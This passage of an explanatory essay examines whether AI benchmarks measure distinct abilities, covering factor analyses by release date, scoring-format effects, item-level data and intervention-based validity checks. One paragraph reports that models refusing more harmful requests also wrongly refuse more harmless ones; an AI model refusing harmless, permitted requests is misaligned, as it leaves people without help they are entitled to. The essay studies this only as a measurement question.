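Developers of leading models no longer publish most parameter counts, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead. The data came from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 12 benchmarks. Four of these were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. Only 96 configurations (models at a particular reasoning setting) had scores on all 12. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds in advance and reported the hypotheses that failed.

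The general factor was at least as strong as in the older models. Benchmarks correlated at 0.79 on average, and the first of three factors explained 74.5% of the shared variation. Differences in release date accounted for about half of the variation in this factor. After Zhu adjusted for date, its share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point threshold. The 95% interval ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so it remains very unclear how much of the factor is due to date. Counting each model once instead of once per setting raised the factor's unadjusted share to 90.2%, so these percentages depend heavily on the makeup of the sample.

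Zhu then tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something the other benchmarks don't. The structural test was whether they form a separate factor. A common rule is to keep a factor only if it explains more variation than factors from random data usually do. The first factor explained about 9.5 benchmarks' worth of variation. The second explained only 0.91, below the threshold of about 1.6, so only the first factor met the rule and the economic benchmarks did not count as a separate factor.

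The predictive test hid one benchmark at a time and estimated its scores from the other 11. For the economic benchmarks, the plain average of the others accounted for 77.1% of the variation. Three factors accounted for 80.8%, a gain of 3.7 percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 5.5). By this test, a single general score misses some of the variation that the other benchmarks can predict.

The two results can be reconciled because the structural rule sets a high bar, especially with only 96 cases, whereas a small but steady improvement is enough to pass the predictive test. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so what the single score misses is not specific to economic tasks. Zhu would have had to hide all four economic tasks at once to find out whether they add anything of their own, since each could help predict the others.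 The gain from using three factors appeared with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

Kearns had also used prediction as a check, with the harder task of estimating how the best fifth of models would score on a hidden set of questions from the scores of the other models. The average error was 1.156 for Kearns's model and 1.473 for a rival method. Kearns's model was more accurate on 12 of the 19 sets, but a fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 19 tosses about 18% of the time, and one set accounted for around 70% of the difference in average error. Even a clear win would have been limited evidence of a trait, for the same reason as with the demand ratings of Zhou and colleagues.

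### Reasoning, knowledge and the marking scheme

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) make the most direct search for convergent and discriminant evidence. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Seventeen covered abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and summarisation, and the other 39 covered aspects of safety, such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. After dropping eight benchmarks that were too easy or had formatting problems, they compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

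Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated strongly with one another, but they correlated about as strongly with scores on knowledge benchmarks. In the example of the four invented tests, this is like finding that memory correlates with planning as strongly as two tests of memory correlate with each other. Only summarisation was distinct from the other abilities. One explanation is that reasoning and knowledge are hard to separate in these models. Another is that a large general factor, which Desai and colleagues acknowledge they did not remove, hides a real difference between them.

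Two benchmarks tended to rank models alike when they had the same scoring format, such as multiple choice, comparing a written answer with a fixed key, or having a second language model judge the answer. This effect was about twice as strong as that of a shared concept. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all others, the effect of the concept disappeared. An examiner could easily mistake correlations that come from a shared format, like those between two maze tests or two card tests, for convergent evidence.

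Individual benchmarks can also be mislabeled. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. This helps explain why BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

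### Looking at single questions

Total scores can hide what a test measures. If a test is half arithmetic and half spelling, a model that gets only the arithmetic right and a model that gets only the spelling right both score 50%. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should publish each model's answer to every question. Its collection, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. With such data, researchers can apply factor analysis to individual questions and check whether a benchmark is coherent enough for a single total to make sense.

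For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them in two ways, once with one ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They judged the predictions on the same ranking measure as Zhou and colleagues, where 0.5 is chance. Separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 on this measure for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. The gain was 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, so the division into reasoning and knowledge explained nothing beyond the differences between individual benchmarks.

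The largest gain, 0.062, was between tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, so a single trait of caution could explain both, and the gain does not prove that the method finds separate traits where they exist. The one-ability model could not represent a trait that raises one score and lowers the other, which may account for much of the gain.

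### Changing one ability at a time

The oldest objection is that a correlation cannot distinguish a trait from something that always accompanies it, and even perfect data on every question would not answer it. If every program with a good memory also plans well, their scores cannot show which ability a test requires. An examiner can find out by changing one ability and leaving the other alone. The invented results below are for a single program that keeps notes and plans its moves.

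| | Memory test | Planning test |
|---|---|---|
| Program unchanged | 80 | 80 |
| Notes removed | 40 | 78 |
| Look-ahead restricted | 79 | 45 |

Suppose that removing a program's notes lowered its score on a memory test to 40 but left its score on a planning test unchanged. This would be good evidence that the tests measure different things, even if their scores correlated at 0.9 across all existing programs. If removing the notes lowered both scores to 40, the supposed planning test would also depend on memory. Psychologists can rarely run such experiments on people, but researchers can copy a program, alter it and test it again with everything else the same.

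The method is harder to apply inside a neural network, where one part may serve many purposes and almost any damage lowers performance. As a control, researchers would need to damage an equally large part that should not matter. Kearns suggests altering the circuits linked to particular abilities, but only as future work. Changes outside the network are easier. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose when OpenAI's researchers changed how much it could remember.

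To check a test of general intelligence, the examiner must change something general about the program, such as its ability to solve many kinds of unfamiliar problems. If the test is valid, teaching the program this ability should raise its score, even when the test resembles none of the problems used in teaching. The score should rise as little as possible if the program is taught only the test's format.

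### Which checks universal tests have had

Researchers have applied few of these checks to tests built on algorithmic complexity, and mostly to one kind of test-taker at a time.

| Check | C-test, Λone, AIQ test and similar tasks |
|---|---|
| Agreement with another intelligence test | C-test and IQ tests, in people only |
| Weaker correlation with tests of other traits | None reported |
| Correlations among the tasks | Worlds based on cellular automata, with simple programs |
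| Control for size or computing power | None reported |
| Prediction of success on different tasks | None reported |
| Change to one ability | Planning effort of MC-AIXI in the AIQ test |

Hernández-Orallo's study of cellular automata used the same kind of world he had earlier used to measure difficulty. The study could cover every policy up to a certain size, so human developers did not select the programs. This avoids the objection that the models in a sample share their training and design. The study examined whether tasks correlate less among more able agents, as Spearman had found in people, and also looked at programs from a 2015 video game competition. The correlations did not weaken with ability in either setting, but two settings were too few to support a general law. A correlation among very small programs is also weak evidence of how the same tasks would correlate in people or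 large models.

Increasing MC-AIXI's planning effort raised its score on the AIQ test. Validating the test by intervention would also require evidence that irrelevant changes do not affect scores, but Vadinský's results with different numbers of symbols make this doubtful.

Researchers could use the same test to study correlations, because each of its thousands of random programs can serve as a question. But six kinds of agent are far too few, since a correlation among six has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Vadinský's 840 versions of MC-AIXI would be enough agents, but they lack variety because they all use the same algorithm. A useful study would test many kinds of learning program, record their computing time so that researchers could control for it, and check the predictions on other tasks.

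A strong general factor in that sample would apply only to programs. To put people on the same scale, researchers would have to give both groups the same tasks, in sessions short enough for a person, and check whether each task has the same loading in both. If remembering arbitrary moves had a high loading among programs and a low one among people, equal total scores would not show that a person and a program had the same level of any ability. The Λone experiment, with 20 people and one algorithm, was too small for this comparison.
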